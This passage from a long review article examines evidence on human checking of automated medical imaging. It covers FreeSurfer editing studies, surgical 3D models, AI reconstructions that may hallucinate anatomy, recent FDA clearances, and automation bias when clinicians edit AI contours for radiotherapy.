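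Editing takes time, so it matters whether correcting a step changes anything that people use. FreeSurfer, free research software that reconstructs the surface of the brain from MRI, is a useful test because a person can correct one stage before the next one runs. It works roughly as follows:

1. It removes the skull and other tissue around the brain. A person can erase fragments that remain.
2. It evens out the brightness of the image. A person can place control points, which set selected white-matter voxels to a fixed brightness, so that the software recognises them.
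3. It separates white matter from the grey matter of the cortex. A person can correct the white-matter label voxel by voxel.
4. It wraps the white matter in a mesh, repairs holes and bridges, and fits a second surface to the outside of the cortex. A person can correct remaining holes or remove tissue that has drawn the outer surface too far out.
5. It divides the cortex into regions and measures them. Cortical thickness is the distance between the inner and outer surfaces.

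After an edit, the software runs again from the affected stage. The reviewer doesn't usually move the final surface directly, so they have to inspect the new result to see whether the edit worked. McCarthy, Ramprashad and colleagues (2015) repeated this cycle up to four times per brain in *A comparison of FreeSurfer-generated data with and without manual intervention*. They show one brain in which control points failed to restore tissue the software had left out.

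Researchers compared edited and unedited reconstructions for 30 people on each of two scanners. Two-thirds of the people had 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, a genetic disorder. Editing did not significantly change the average surface area of any of the 34 brain regions on either scanner. On the weaker, 1.5-tesla scanner, it significantly changed the average white-matter volume in two regions and the average thickness in two. On the 3-tesla scanner, it changed the average thickness in seven regions and the white-matter volume in none. Editing did not generally make differences between patients and healthy people easier to detect.

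These averages can hide changes in individual people. On the weaker scanner, the average surface area of the parahippocampal region, near the base of the brain, differed by less than 3 per cent between the edited and unedited versions. But the intraclass correlation, which measures how well the versions agree person by person and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.21. Some people's values must have risen while others fell. The researchers also corrected the skull removal by hand before making either version, so even the "unedited" results included some manual correction.

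In *Obesity associated with increased brain age from midlife*, Ronan, Alexander-Bloch and colleagues (2016) couldn't edit their whole collection of brain scans, so they edited 100 chosen at random to test whether editing changed the measurements. One person also rated every reconstruction "good", "adequate" or "poor". For good and adequate reconstructions, editing made no significant difference to white-matter volume, surface area or average thickness, and the mean change was zero.

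This suggests that editing reconstructions that already look acceptable makes little difference, at least for studies of whole-brain measurements. A missing fold would barely affect a brain's total surface area. The researchers excluded all 33 poor reconstructions, which were more common among older people, from the main study. At the overall rate of about 7 per cent, the random sample would have contained only about seven poor reconstructions, too few to show reliably how much editing helps them.

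Children are harder to scan because they move more, and FreeSurfer fits their brains to an atlas made from adults. In *Investigating the Added Value of FreeSurfer's Manual Editing Procedure*, a study of the brain's reading network, Beelen, Phan and colleagues (2020) edited the reconstructions of 54 children aged five and six, 16 of whom later turned out to have dyslexia. They corrected all five kinds of error (skull, brightness, holes in the surface, white matter and outer surface), ran the software again, and repeated the process where necessary.

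Editing raised the average surface area of the regions studied by about 5 per cent and lowered their average thickness by just under 1 per cent. The changes were consistent from child to child, with intraclass correlations above 0.9 in every region. The clearest difference between children with and without dyslexia, in the area of the fusiform gyrus, appeared in both the edited and unedited versions. Of two borderline results, one became statistically significant after editing and the other stopped being significant. A researcher's conclusions about those regions could therefore have depended on which version they reported.

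Pulli and colleagues studied 134 five-year-olds and excluded 13 because of badly flawed reconstructions. Editing took from 45 minutes for a clear scan to more than three hours for a poor one. The average was about two hours, compared with the 30 or so minutes given in FreeSurfer's instructions. Editing changed average cortical thickness by less than 2 per cent in all 68 regions, and the change was statistically significant in 11. The largest change was 0.05 mm, which is more than a child's cortex normally changes in a year.

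Editing also made more of the data usable. The team checked the reconstructions for 61 of the children before and after editing. Of 4,148 regions, they rejected 637 (15 per cent) before editing and 453 (11 per cent) after. Editing took two hours per child, or about 40 minutes for each additional usable region. The comparison wasn't blind, because the reviewers consulted the edited images when an unedited one was borderline.

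The team usually had to exclude a region where the outer surface cut through the cortex, rather than correct it. Their attempts to correct the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, mostly failed. They also gave up on removing a large vein from the outer surface because the work was slow and had little effect on the results.

Reviewers' decisions also varied with how they viewed the surface. In one check, they scrolled through the slices with the surfaces drawn on top. In the other, they followed a protocol from the ENIGMA research consortium and looked at prepared pictures of the surface from outside and of selected slices. For the left middle temporal region, they accepted 119 of 121 reconstructions in the first check and 77 in the second. For the left precuneus, they accepted 91 and 110, respectively. The two checks had different rules as well as different views, but it would be risky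 to assume that either finds every fault.

Editing moved the measurements in opposite directions in the two studies of young children. Beelen and colleagues found larger areas and a thinner cortex after editing, while Pulli and colleagues found smaller areas and, in most regions with a significant change, a thicker cortex. The editing rules differed, with Pulli's team mostly erasing excess white matter and doing less to correct the outer surface. The studies also used different scanners and software versions. Anyone who describes a reconstruction as "manually corrected" therefore needs to say which faults the editors looked for.

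For research that compares groups, these studies give little reason to edit every acceptable reconstruction. But a surgeon needs one patient's model to be right, and a consistent average across patients doesn't ensure that. Beelen and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend aiming for the most accurate result when a model will guide an individual's diagnosis or treatment. If software missed a vein in one liver out of 100, restoring it would hardly change the average volume of the 100 vein trees, but it could change that patient's operation.

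### Comparing surgical models with the operation

The FreeSurfer studies had no independent measure of whether the edited surface was closer to the real brain. Surgeons can check a model against the anatomy they see during an operation, but they usually expose only what the operation requires, so an error elsewhere may never be found.

Fletcher, Lung and colleagues (2025), in *Inter‐rater and intra‐rater reliability of multi‐slice CT*, studied the blood vessels around the right side of the colon. Surgeons need to know the layout of these vessels for an operation that removes the bowel with its surrounding tissue and ties the vessels close to where they begin. One researcher segmented 66 CT scans by hand, and a radiologist validated the results. Software then built the meshes, reduced the number of triangles and smoothed the surfaces. The researcher and the radiologist also compared the models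 with videos of the operations.

Four expert surgeons answered the same questions about each patient's vessels, once from the CT and once from the 3D model. They agreed with one another more when using the models (average kappa 0.6, against 0.1 with CT) and gave more correct answers (90 per cent, against 79 per cent). When they repeated 20 cases three months later, their answers also matched their earlier ones better with the models.

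The models therefore seem to make the vessels much easier to read. But agreement between surgeons doesn't show that a model is correct, because if smoothing had removed a vein, all four would probably have agreed that it wasn't there.

The accuracy figures have a related problem. The correct answers came from what surgeons saw during the operations and from an image review by the radiologist who had validated the models, so any mistake this radiologist made both times would count as correct. The models had also passed a comparison with videos of the operations, which is impossible before surgery.

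The models did not always help. When asked whether the patient had a right colic vein, the surgeons answered correctly only 32 per cent of the time with CT and 28 per cent with the models. In one patient, their overall accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower with the model than with CT. Hospitals that use such models should keep the original CT slices available to the surgeon.

Segmentation was also slow, taking a median of 75 minutes for the 47 scans with slices between 1 and 2.5 mm thick and 140 minutes for those with the thinnest slices. A person drew these models from scratch, so the results don't show how often someone would catch an automated program's mistakes.

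Bocșe, Iancu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Three-Dimensional CT Reconstruction in Complex Emergency Hepato-Pancreato-Biliary Surgery*, came closer to testing an automated process with human review. They studied five emergency operations on the liver, pancreas, bile ducts and nearby organs, all performed by the same surgeon. After the operations, an AI program segmented the original CT scans and a radiologist corrected the result. The corrections were usually minor and generally took about ten minutes or less.

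The radiologist didn't know what the surgeon had found. Another researcher, who didn't know what the models showed, extracted the surgical findings from the operative notes and photographs. The team then compared the models with these findings on up to five points, such as the location of the disease, how far it extended along a vessel, and whether it had invaded the vessel or only pressed on it. They matched on every point that applied to each patient.

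One patient had a tumour touching the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood to the heart from the lower body. The emergency CT report mentioned the contact only in general terms. The model showed the extent of the contact, and the surgeon had to remove part of the vein's wall during the operation.

Blinding both sides was a good precaution, but with five matches out of five, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. The radiologist also had time to study the scans again, whereas the original report came from a colleague on call in an emergency. Bocșe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the 3D model from that of an unhurried second reading.

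Neither surgical study compared its models before and after review. In Bocșe and colleagues' series, the program's uncorrected output might have matched the operations just as well, or the radiologist might have corrected an error that would have changed the surgeon's plan.

A hospital could find out by saving both versions of each model. After the operation, someone who doesn't know which version is which would compare them with what the surgeon found. The comparison would be useful only when the versions differ in a way the surgeon could see. If that happened in 5 per cent of cases, 200 operations would yield about ten useful comparisons, so several hospitals would probably have to pool their cases.

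## Reconstructions that infer anatomy the scan did not record

In the checks described so far, the reviewer goes back to the scan, which showed the liver vein missing from the reconstruction. Some software, however, produces 3D images of anatomy that the scanner recorded only partly, so a reviewer who doubts the result may have no slice to check it against.

### Labelling and estimating

The ultrasound program described in RIVANNA's *FDA grants 510(k) clearance for BoneEnhance* (2026) only labels the image, colouring bone and other tissues. The original image stays visible underneath, so a reviewer can compare the labels with it.

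Other programs estimate anatomy that the scan did not record. One kind builds a 3D volume from X-rays taken at a limited number of angles. Another converts an MRI scan into an image that looks like CT, even though hard bone gives almost no signal on ordinary MRI. Some MRI scanners collect only part of the usual data to save time, and software estimates the rest. GE HealthCare claims that its Sonic DL software shortens scans by up to 86 per cent compared with collecting all the data. If scan time is proportional to the amount of data, a scan shortened by 86 per cent records about a seventh of it.

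An ordinary CT image is also calculated from X-ray measurements, but the scanner takes hundreds of views from all around the patient, which leaves much less to guess.

### Different anatomies, same X-rays

Suppose a vertebra has broken and two equal bone fragments lie near it. Seen from above, the fragments are at opposite corners of a square. In arrangement A they are at the front left and back right, and in arrangement B they are at the front right and back left.

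| X-ray taken | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| From the front | One shadow on the left, one on the right | The same |
| From the side | One shadow at the front, one at the back | The same |
| Along the diagonal from front left to back right | One dense shadow | Two separate, fainter shadows |

Nobody can tell from the first two X-rays which arrangement the patient has. This assumes parallel beams. Real beams spread out, so the fragment nearer the source looks slightly larger, but that is a weak clue if the fragments' true sizes are unknown. Two X-rays leave far more undetermined in a real volume, where a single slice of 100 by 100 voxels has 10,000 unknown values and two views of it supply 200 measurements.

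The algorithm fills the gap with what it has learned from other patients. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A after the X-rays = odds of A before × (probability of these X-rays if A is true / probability if B is true)

Both arrangements produce the same X-rays, so the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If A was 19 times as common as B in the training data, the algorithm will favour A by 19 to 1, however sharp the X-rays are. A program that minimises the average squared error might also show faint fragments in B's corners, at 5 per cent of their normal density. A program trained to produce realistic images would more likely show a crisp A every time, which would be wrong for every patient with B.

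Accelerated MRI has the same problem, because two images that differ only in the data the scanner skipped fit the recorded data equally well.

### Why a plausible image is hard to question

Overlay review, described under "Checking the segmentation", compares an outline with an independent image. If the software estimated the image too, the outline and the image can match and both be wrong. For example, if a patient has arrangement B but the outlined fragments and the 3D volume both show arrangement A, a reviewer might see a perfect fit.

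When software makes a CT-like image from MRI, the reviewer can at least lay the estimated bone over the MRI. But *Generating a Synthetic Lumbar CT from a Standard MRI Protocol* (Shilo, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that the slices in routine spine MRI are 3 to 5 mm thick, and some horizontal scans cover only the discs, not the vertebrae. The MRI is therefore less able to confirm the finer details of the estimated bone.

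Clinicians can often recognise ordinary artefacts, such as streaks from metal. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) contrasts these with "hallucinations", in which a network adds a false structure or removes a true one and the result may pass for normal anatomy. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) defines hallucinations as realistic, plausible content that is false when compared with reference scans. A hospital that uses reconstruction software to avoid a reference scan can't make that comparison for its own patient.

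A poor scan normally looks poor, which warns the reader to be careful. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) points out that when a neural network reconstructs the image, its appearance may no longer reflect the quality of the measurements.

Statistical shape models, an alternative to neural networks, limit the reconstruction to variations on the shapes of earlier patients' anatomy. Kitware's *2D to 3D Reconstruction in Medical Imaging* argues that shape models' errors are easier to recognise, while some network failures are nearly impossible to identify without knowing the true anatomy. Kitware develops shape models, so it has an interest in the comparison. Shape models can also mislead, because a model built only from intact vertebrae will tend to make a broken one look intact.

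### What reader studies have tested

In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight readers assessed 120 cases. The full scan took between 3 minutes 18 seconds and 8 minutes 40 seconds, and sixfold acceleration cut this to between 33 and 87 seconds. Readers' detection of clinically significant cancer did not fall significantly, but it trended downward (p = 0.08), so some loss is quite possible. At threefold acceleration, the readers rated image quality higher than for the full scan even though the scanner had recorded less, so apparent quality is evidently a poor guide to how much of an image was measured.

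*Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training* tested a generative network on scans with data removed to imitate twofold acceleration. Two neuroradiologists rated the images without knowing which were accelerated. One read scans from all 80 subjects and gave the outlines of grey matter, white matter and the brain's fluid-filled ventricles an average of 4.9 on the accelerated images and 4.8 on the standard ones. The other read scans from 21 subjects and found no significant difference except in noise, where the standard images were better. These ratings measure how clear the anatomy looked, so a sharp but false structure could have scored just as well.

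In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers compared two kinds of neural-network reconstruction, and two of them each missed a metastasis on one version that they found on the other. The choice of reconstruction may therefore affect whether a reader finds a tumour, though readers can also miss a lesion in one session and find it in the next when the reconstruction is the same.

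The FDA's August 2026 summary for BoneMRI, which makes CT-like bone images from MRI, describes another study. It tested a different function of the product, computing T1-weighted images (a common type of MRI image) from another MRI scan. Three radiologists read the computed and conventional images of 59 cases, with a month between diagnostic readings. Across broad categories of disease, the results differed by −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points, well within the allowed loss of 10 points.

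This is good evidence that the computed images support the same broad diagnoses. It is weaker evidence that the images contain no hallucinated details, since two readers can agree that a spine is degenerating even when one of them is looking at a false bone spur. Even if none of the 59 cases had contained a hallucination, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent.

Some evaluations measure clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses. According to Innolitics, 13 clinicians reviewed 110 examinations to assess image quality, artefacts and diagnostic confidence for GE software that removes streaks from 3D C-arm images. But a reader can be more confident in a clean image without being right more often.

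*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) takes its main figures on human review from studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays. Programs had false-positive rates of 5.8 to 27.6 per cent, which radiologists' review reduced to between 2.4 and 12.6 per cent. Those radiologists had an advantage over a surgeon looking at an inferred fragment, because they could look for each suspected nodule on the original X-ray.

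None of these results shows how often readers recognise an invented or erased structure. To find out, researchers could take patients who had both a full and a reduced scan, and select cases in which the software demonstrably added or removed something. They could then mix these with accurate reconstructions and ask readers to mark anything they doubted, without showing them the full scan.

### Two clearances in 2026

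In July 2026, the FDA cleared 3D-Anywhere, software from Provect AI that turns X-rays from a C-arm into a 3D volume. A C-arm is an X-ray machine on a curved arm, common in operating rooms. Staff secure a rigid frame with markers next to the anatomy being imaged, and the software uses the frame to work out the position each X-ray was taken from. The FDA summary mentions an "AI enabled utility" but doesn't explain what it does or give the number of X-rays or the range of angles, so it is unclear how much of the volume comes from measurement and how much from learned expectations.

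Provect AI tested the software on phantoms (test objects), cadavers and simulated data made from CT scans. The results met preset criteria for geometric accuracy, resolution, noise and bone visibility, and physicians confirmed that the images looked suitably like CT. The summary doesn't give the criteria, the number of physicians or the number of images they saw, and it lists clinical testing as "Not performed".

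The permitted use covers high-contrast anatomy, such as bone, in adults. It excludes procedures involving low-contrast tissue or liquids, and the software is not meant to replace C-arm X-rays, CT or MRI for diagnosis. The summary describes no check for the surgeon to make on the finished volume, although the product's instructions may contain one. Surgeons can export the volume to another company's navigation system, which shows the position of their instruments on the image, so an error in the volume could misdirect a screw.

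Provect AI (2026) advertises 3D imaging "without a CT scanner" and points to demand from outpatient surgery centres, which have historically lacked access to CT. The software isn't supposed to replace CT, but a surgeon at one of these centres who doubts the 3D volume can't easily order a CT scan to check it.

The October clearance was for NextMR, from the company MRI2CT. *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (2026), in Imaging Technology News, reports that NextMR generates 3D images of the bones of the lower spine from a routine MRI in under a minute. The company's goal is an "MRI-only workflow" for spine care. The FDA summary for NextMR does not appear to be public yet, so it isn't clear what the company validated for the clearance or what it tells users to verify.

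Shilo and colleagues' study, which doesn't name NextMR, tested MRI2CT's method on 121 patients who had both CT and MRI. The network had been trained on more than 1,000 pairs of CT and MRI scans. For each of over 500 vertebrae, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square distance between the real and estimated surfaces, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. The median was 0.57 mm, within the 1 mm that Shilo and colleagues give as the largest tolerable error for placing screws, but for one vertebra in twenty the distance was 1.05 mm or more. The estimated width of the pedicle, the narrow bridge of bone that holds the screw, was wrong by at least 1.6 mm in one case in twenty.

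An average over a whole vertebra can also hide a serious local error. If 98 per cent of the surface is off by 0.3 mm and 2 per cent by 4 mm, the root-mean-square distance is only 0.64 mm.

The direction of measurement also affects which errors are detected. According to the paper, though it is not entirely consistent about this, the researchers measured from every point on the CT surface to the nearest point on the estimated one. This distance rises when bone is missing, but not when invented bone floats beside the vertebra, because every real point still has the same estimated surface nearby. To detect invented bone, the researchers would also have had to measure from the estimated surface to the CT surface.

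Shilo and colleagues excluded vertebrae with fractures or screws, so their results provide little evidence about the patients for whom the model's learned expectations are most likely to be wrong. The paper declares no competing interests, although two of its authors work for MRI2CT. Another author, the surgeon Frank Phillips, praises NextMR in the company's announcement.

### The checks that remain

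Software can check a finished 3D model by reprojection, which means calculating the X-rays the model would produce and comparing them with the real ones. This can reveal a bone in the wrong place or a wrongly estimated camera angle. It can't distinguish arrangement A from arrangement B, because both fit the measured X-rays. A stronger version leaves out one X-ray, builds the model from the others and tests whether the model predicts the one left out. Leaving out the diagonal view for this test would expose the mistake in the example. Noise might still hide a thin fragment, and no reprojection can show that the patient moved after the last X-ray.

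Software can also check an accelerated MRI image against the data the scanner recorded, but again not against the data it skipped. CT-like images made from MRI have no equally direct test because the MRI signal doesn't determine how strongly bone absorbs X-rays. A reviewer can compare the edges of the bone with the MRI slices but can't confirm what lies between them.

Looking at the image without the enhancement can also help. *Hallucinations in medical devices* gives the example of a radiologist who switches off a smoothing option because it may have over-smoothed a lesion. With accelerated MRI, a plain reconstruction would show how blurred or noisy the evidence is, but a small lesion might be invisible in both versions.

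Repeating the scan with the same software may reveal an error caused by movement, but an error that comes from the training data will probably recur. A CT scan is a much more independent check, but it involves the radiation and delay that the software was meant to avoid. One compromise is to order CT for patients unlike those in the validation studies, such as anyone with a suspected fracture or earlier spinal surgery. CT can confirm the shape of each vertebra, but the vertebrae may be aligned differently when the patient is on the operating table.

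During the operation, a surgeon using navigation can touch a recognisable point of bone with a tracked pointer and check whether the screen shows the pointer at the same point. This catches a shifted image, or a wrong shape where the bone is exposed. It reveals little about the inside of a pedicle, and touching one point can't reveal a rotation. If the image is rotated by 3 degrees around that point, a spot 50 mm away will be off by 2.6 mm. Touching several widely spaced points helps, provided the system didn't already use them for alignment. An ordinary X-ray with the instrument in place is another check, although a screw that has barely broken through the side of the bone can still appear to be inside it.

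Limits on permitted use exclude some unsuitable patients. According to BoneMRI's summary, the software is not for diagnosing or monitoring tumours, and its images are not intended to replace CT "in general". The software enforces some limits itself. For example, it does not compute T1-weighted images for patients under 18 or for the pelvis. It can read the patient's age and body region from the scan file, but the tumour limit depends on someone knowing or suspecting that the patient has a tumour.

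## How the automated result influences the reviewer

A reviewer of an automated outline sees an answer before working out their own. Automation bias can then lead them to approve it with too little scrutiny. Even a reviewer who looks carefully and makes edits may anchor on the automated outline and keep their version too close to it, as clinicians in the OSAIRIS test seem to have done. A reviewer may also leave an outline unedited for reasons unrelated to either effect.

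### Why a reviewer might leave an outline alone

When an oncologist approves an automated prostate outline without changing it, the record shows an approval and no edits, but not the reason. The outline may have been right. It may have been 2 mm too tight at the front, and the oncologist noticed but judged that the safety margin would make up for it. Or it may have stopped 8 mm too early at the lower end, and the oncologist never scrolled that far.

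Researchers need a reference standard that wasn't made by editing the software's output to check whether an oncologist's edited outline is right. To find out whether the software influenced the oncologist, they also need an outline of the same scan that the same oncologist drew without seeing the automated one. If this manual outline is close to the reference and the edited one lies between it and the software's, the software probably led the oncologist away from a better answer. The people judging the outlines shouldn't know how each one was made, because many experts have opinions about software that could bias their judgement.

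Even a study with all of this can't distinguish a considered decision from a careless one. A dose calculation can show that an error was harmless, but not whether the oncologist knew that. To find out, researchers would have to ask about each difference afterwards or record which slices the oncologist opened.

The measured effect of showing reviewers an automated result can also depend on which labels are treated as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis before and after seeing the output of a deliberately imperfect program. According to the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays, seeing the output changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays and found 23 of them too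 ambiguous to call. According to their grades for the other 27, seeing the output changed 61 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

Students followed the program into an error in 15.6 per cent of answers according to the original labels, and in 7.8 per cent according to the new grades. Just over half of this drop came from leaving out the ambiguous X-rays. The new graders often disagreed with one another too, so their grades may be no more accurate than the original labels. Students classifying knees are very different from oncologists outlining a prostate, but a study of either group will count copying the software's mistakes as correct if the reference contains those mistakes.

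### Early blinded tests

In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022) tried to rule out automation bias with a blinded test in Florence. Their software, an older kind, copies outlines from similar earlier patients and deforms them to fit the new scan. Five oncologists outlined pelvic organs and lymph nodes on six patients' scans, both by hand and by editing the software's outlines. Four of them later judged a mixture of their own and colleagues' outlines without knowing who had made each one or how.

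The test produced 96 pairs of outlines, one manual and one edited, by the same oncologist. The judges accepted both outlines in 81 pairs, neither in three, only the edited one in eight and only the manual one in four. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that it detected no bias. But only the 12 pairs in which the judges accepted just one outline could reveal a difference, and at least ten of them would have had to favour the same type of outline to reach significance. The judges also had no reference to compare the outlines with, and an oncologist who overlooks a fault while editing may well overlook it again while judging.

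Labels made with software can also score higher than manual ones in a blinded comparison. *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied labels of internal bleeding on the CT scans of 57 injured patients. A radiologist with 15 years of trauma experience graded the labels from 1 to 9 without knowing their source. Labels an expert drew from scratch averaged 7.8, the same as the software's unedited labels. Software labels that the expert had edited averaged 8.4. Editing took a median of 69 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for drawing from scratch.

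An earlier program from the same group labelled small pools of blood that the expert had missed. In another patient, the expert labelled a piece of bladder wall as blood, but the program did not. A study that treated the expert's labels as correct would have counted all of these differences as errors by the program.

The grader also tried to tell the program's unedited labels from the expert's in 18 patients and was wrong in 12. In at least one of these 12, the expert had left out part of a pelvic bleed and the grader attributed the omission to the program. If the grader had known who or what produced each set of labels, this prejudice against the program could have affected the grades.

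Dreizin and colleagues argue that higher grades for edited labels rule out harmful automation bias, but a good average can hide an occasional omission that both the expert and the grader missed. They also tested only one expert and one grader, on labels made for research.

In *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023) looked for the effect in routine work. Their program outlined the bladder, the rectum and the femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones) on MRI scans for pelvic radiotherapy. In the first 30 patients, planners left unedited over 95 per cent of the femoral head slices, 68 per cent of the rectum slices and 60 per cent of the bladder slices.

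The median Dice between the final rectum outlines and the program's was 0.98. It was only 0.87 when the researchers tested the program on earlier patients, whose outlines planners had made without it. The program therefore seems to have changed what planners considered a finished outline.

To see whether the outlines had become worse, three expert planners outlined 20 patients from scratch, ten treated before the program was introduced and ten after, without knowing which were which. Dice between the experts' consensus and the outlines used in treatment rose from 0.91 to 0.93 for the femoral heads. For the rectum it fell from 0.88 to 0.85. This fall was not statistically significant, but with ten patients in each group the study could easily have missed a real decline. The highest doses to the bladder and rectum did not change significantly either. Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that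 automation bias occurred but did little harm. They studied only healthy organs, though, and tumour targets are often harder to see.

### The 2025 prostate study

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, included a target and collected most of the data needed to detect anchoring. Two oncologists in Iran, each with over ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs of 15 patients by hand. They repeated the work at least two weeks later, believing they were seeing new patients. Two months after the manual phase, they edited a commercial program's outlines of the same patients, again twice, without access to their earlier work. A radiologist and two oncologists then agreed on a reference outline.

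Editing automated outlines instead of drawing by hand made the oncologists much more consistent. Dice overlap between their outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the target and from 0.76 to 0.90 for the rectum. Each oncologist also agreed more closely with their own earlier attempt.

For accuracy, Arjmandi and colleagues added ten more patients and compared every outline with the consensus. The table gives the average Dice.

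| Structure | Program alone | Oncologist A, manual | Oncologist A, edited | Oncologist B, manual | Oncologist B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Right femoral head | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Left femoral head | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

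When the oncologists edited the program's target outlines, Dice rose about two-thirds of the way from the program's score to the score each oncologist achieved by hand. Oncologist B's edited targets had an average HD95 of 11.8 mm, which was worse than the program's 9.7 mm and more than twice the 5.4 mm of the manual outlines. Where the program's outlines were already good, as with the bladder, editing them worked at least as well as drawing new ones by hand.

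The paper doesn't say whether the two oncologists on the panel were judging their own work. If they were, the reference may be biased towards their manual outlines. The average HD95 between the two oncologists' manual rectum outlines was also 20.1 mm, yet their averages against the consensus were only 4.1 and 2.8 mm. The extra ten patients can't explain a discrepancy this large, so the Dice scores are probably more reliable.

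Arjmandi and colleagues call the pattern possible automation bias but also suggest that the oncologists may have consciously accepted outlines that were good enough. For nine patients per oncologist, they tested the effect on dose by making a new treatment plan for each outline. Every plan met the hospital's dose criteria, which seems to support the oncologists' judgement. But they apparently measured each plan's dose to the target on the same outline used to make the plan. As the wrong margins in Court and colleagues' study showed, a plan can meet its dose criteria for a faulty outline and still give the real target too little radiation.

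A second test shows that dose coverage can be misleading. The researchers kept the plan made for the consensus outline and measured how well it covered the oncologists' outlines. In one patient, the edited target had a lower Dice score than the manual one (0.79 against 0.84) but better coverage, with 95 per cent of the planning volume receiving at least 65 gray, compared with 62 gray for the manual target. The edited outline was too small in the middle, and a smaller shape fits more easily inside the high-dose region.

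### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

A simple model of anchoring treats the final border as a compromise between the software's border and the one the reviewer would have drawn alone:

final error = a × software's error + (1 − a) × reviewer's own error

where a is the strength of the anchor. At 0 the reviewer ignores the software, and at 1 they accept its border unchanged.

Suppose the software draws a border 6 mm too far in. Working alone, one oncologist would have drawn it 2 mm too far in and another 2 mm too far out. If a, the weight each gives the software's border, is 0.7, their final borders are 4.8 mm and 3.6 mm too far in. They now differ by 1.2 mm instead of 4 mm, but both are much further from the truth than if they had worked alone. Because both started from the same outline, the software's error cancels out when they compare their borders, so their agreement can't reveal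 it.

Researchers have measured agreement far more often than bias. In *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automated outlines. Agreement improved in nearly all the studies, but Darby and colleagues warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. They name the prostate study as the only one that explicitly assessed automation bias, although Casati and colleagues' blinded test is also among the 25.

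The largest improvements call for particular caution. In a seven-centre study by Pang and colleagues, which the review includes, the Dice score for the brachial plexus (a bundle of nerves near the shoulder that is hard to see on CT) was about 0.33 without software and nearly 0.9 with it. If experts could barely agree on where the nerves were, most of them presumably kept the software's version because they had no firm view.

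### The 2026 bladder study

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured the strength of anchoring more directly by giving the same physicians different starting outlines for the same scan. They studied bladder cancer treatment in Essen, Germany, where staff scan the patient at each session, adjust the outlines and make a new plan while the patient lies on the treatment table.

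The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions from nine patients for places where two algorithms put the target's border more than 5 mm apart. They chose 13 such places from ten sessions, all near landmarks such as the pubic bone or calcium deposits in the prostate. By aligning these landmarks, they could copy the correct border from an earlier scan in the same session.

Thirteen physicians each corrected the target outline for all ten sessions three times, starting once from each algorithm's outline and once from a plain copy of the earlier outline. They did this over up to three months, in random order, without knowing where each outline came from. The screen showed the earlier scan, with its correct outline, beside the new scan.

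In 151 of 169 comparisons (89 per cent), the algorithm with the worse starting border also had the worse border after the physicians' corrections. Full correction would have removed this difference. The physicians did see that something was wrong, since they made the larger correction to the worse border in 119 comparisons, but they usually corrected too little. On average, about 70 per cent of the error remained (a = 0.7 in the model). The share ranged from 43 per cent for the most effective physician to 103 per cent for one whose edits did not reduce the error.

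Experience helped a little. Physicians with over two years of contouring experience left a smaller share of the error uncorrected than those with less experience, by about 12 or 13 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar difference in diagnosis, with automation bias rates of 42 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and 30 per cent among the most experienced.

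Guberina and colleagues found that combining the physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus hardly helped, as about 62 per cent of the error remained. A second reviewer who starts from the same automated outline is therefore a weak safeguard, and a reference standard made from edited outlines will contain some of the software's error.

The physicians had at most 100 minutes for ten cases, an average of ten minutes each. The study didn't vary this limit, so it is unclear how much of the error came from time pressure. In real treatment, the bladder keeps filling while physicians work, so giving them longer would leave the outline more out of date.

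The 70 per cent figure may not apply everywhere, because the researchers chose places where the algorithms disagreed strongly and all the physicians came from one hospital. Nobody drew an outline from scratch, so the study doesn't show whether that would have been more accurate. In some places the physicians may not have been able to see the true border, and staying near the starting outline would then be reasonable. Even so, the patient's treatment would depend partly on which algorithm the hospital uses.

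Errors that physicians leave uncorrected can affect the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin around the consensus outlines, 23 per cent of the test areas would have received too little radiation, compared with 8 per cent with a 7 mm margin. Guberina and colleagues recommend that margins allow for these errors, but a wider margin also exposes more healthy tissue to radiation.

### When anchoring helps

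Some anchoring may be good for patients. If two oncologists would outline the same prostate differently, the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty, and a good starting outline reduces that dependence. The results for the bladder and femoral heads in the prostate study, the femoral heads in Abdulkadir and colleagues' study, and the bleeding labels all support this.

The model gives a rough idea of how good the starting outline has to be. If the reviewers' own errors average out to zero and have a standard deviation of σ, anchoring reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error when

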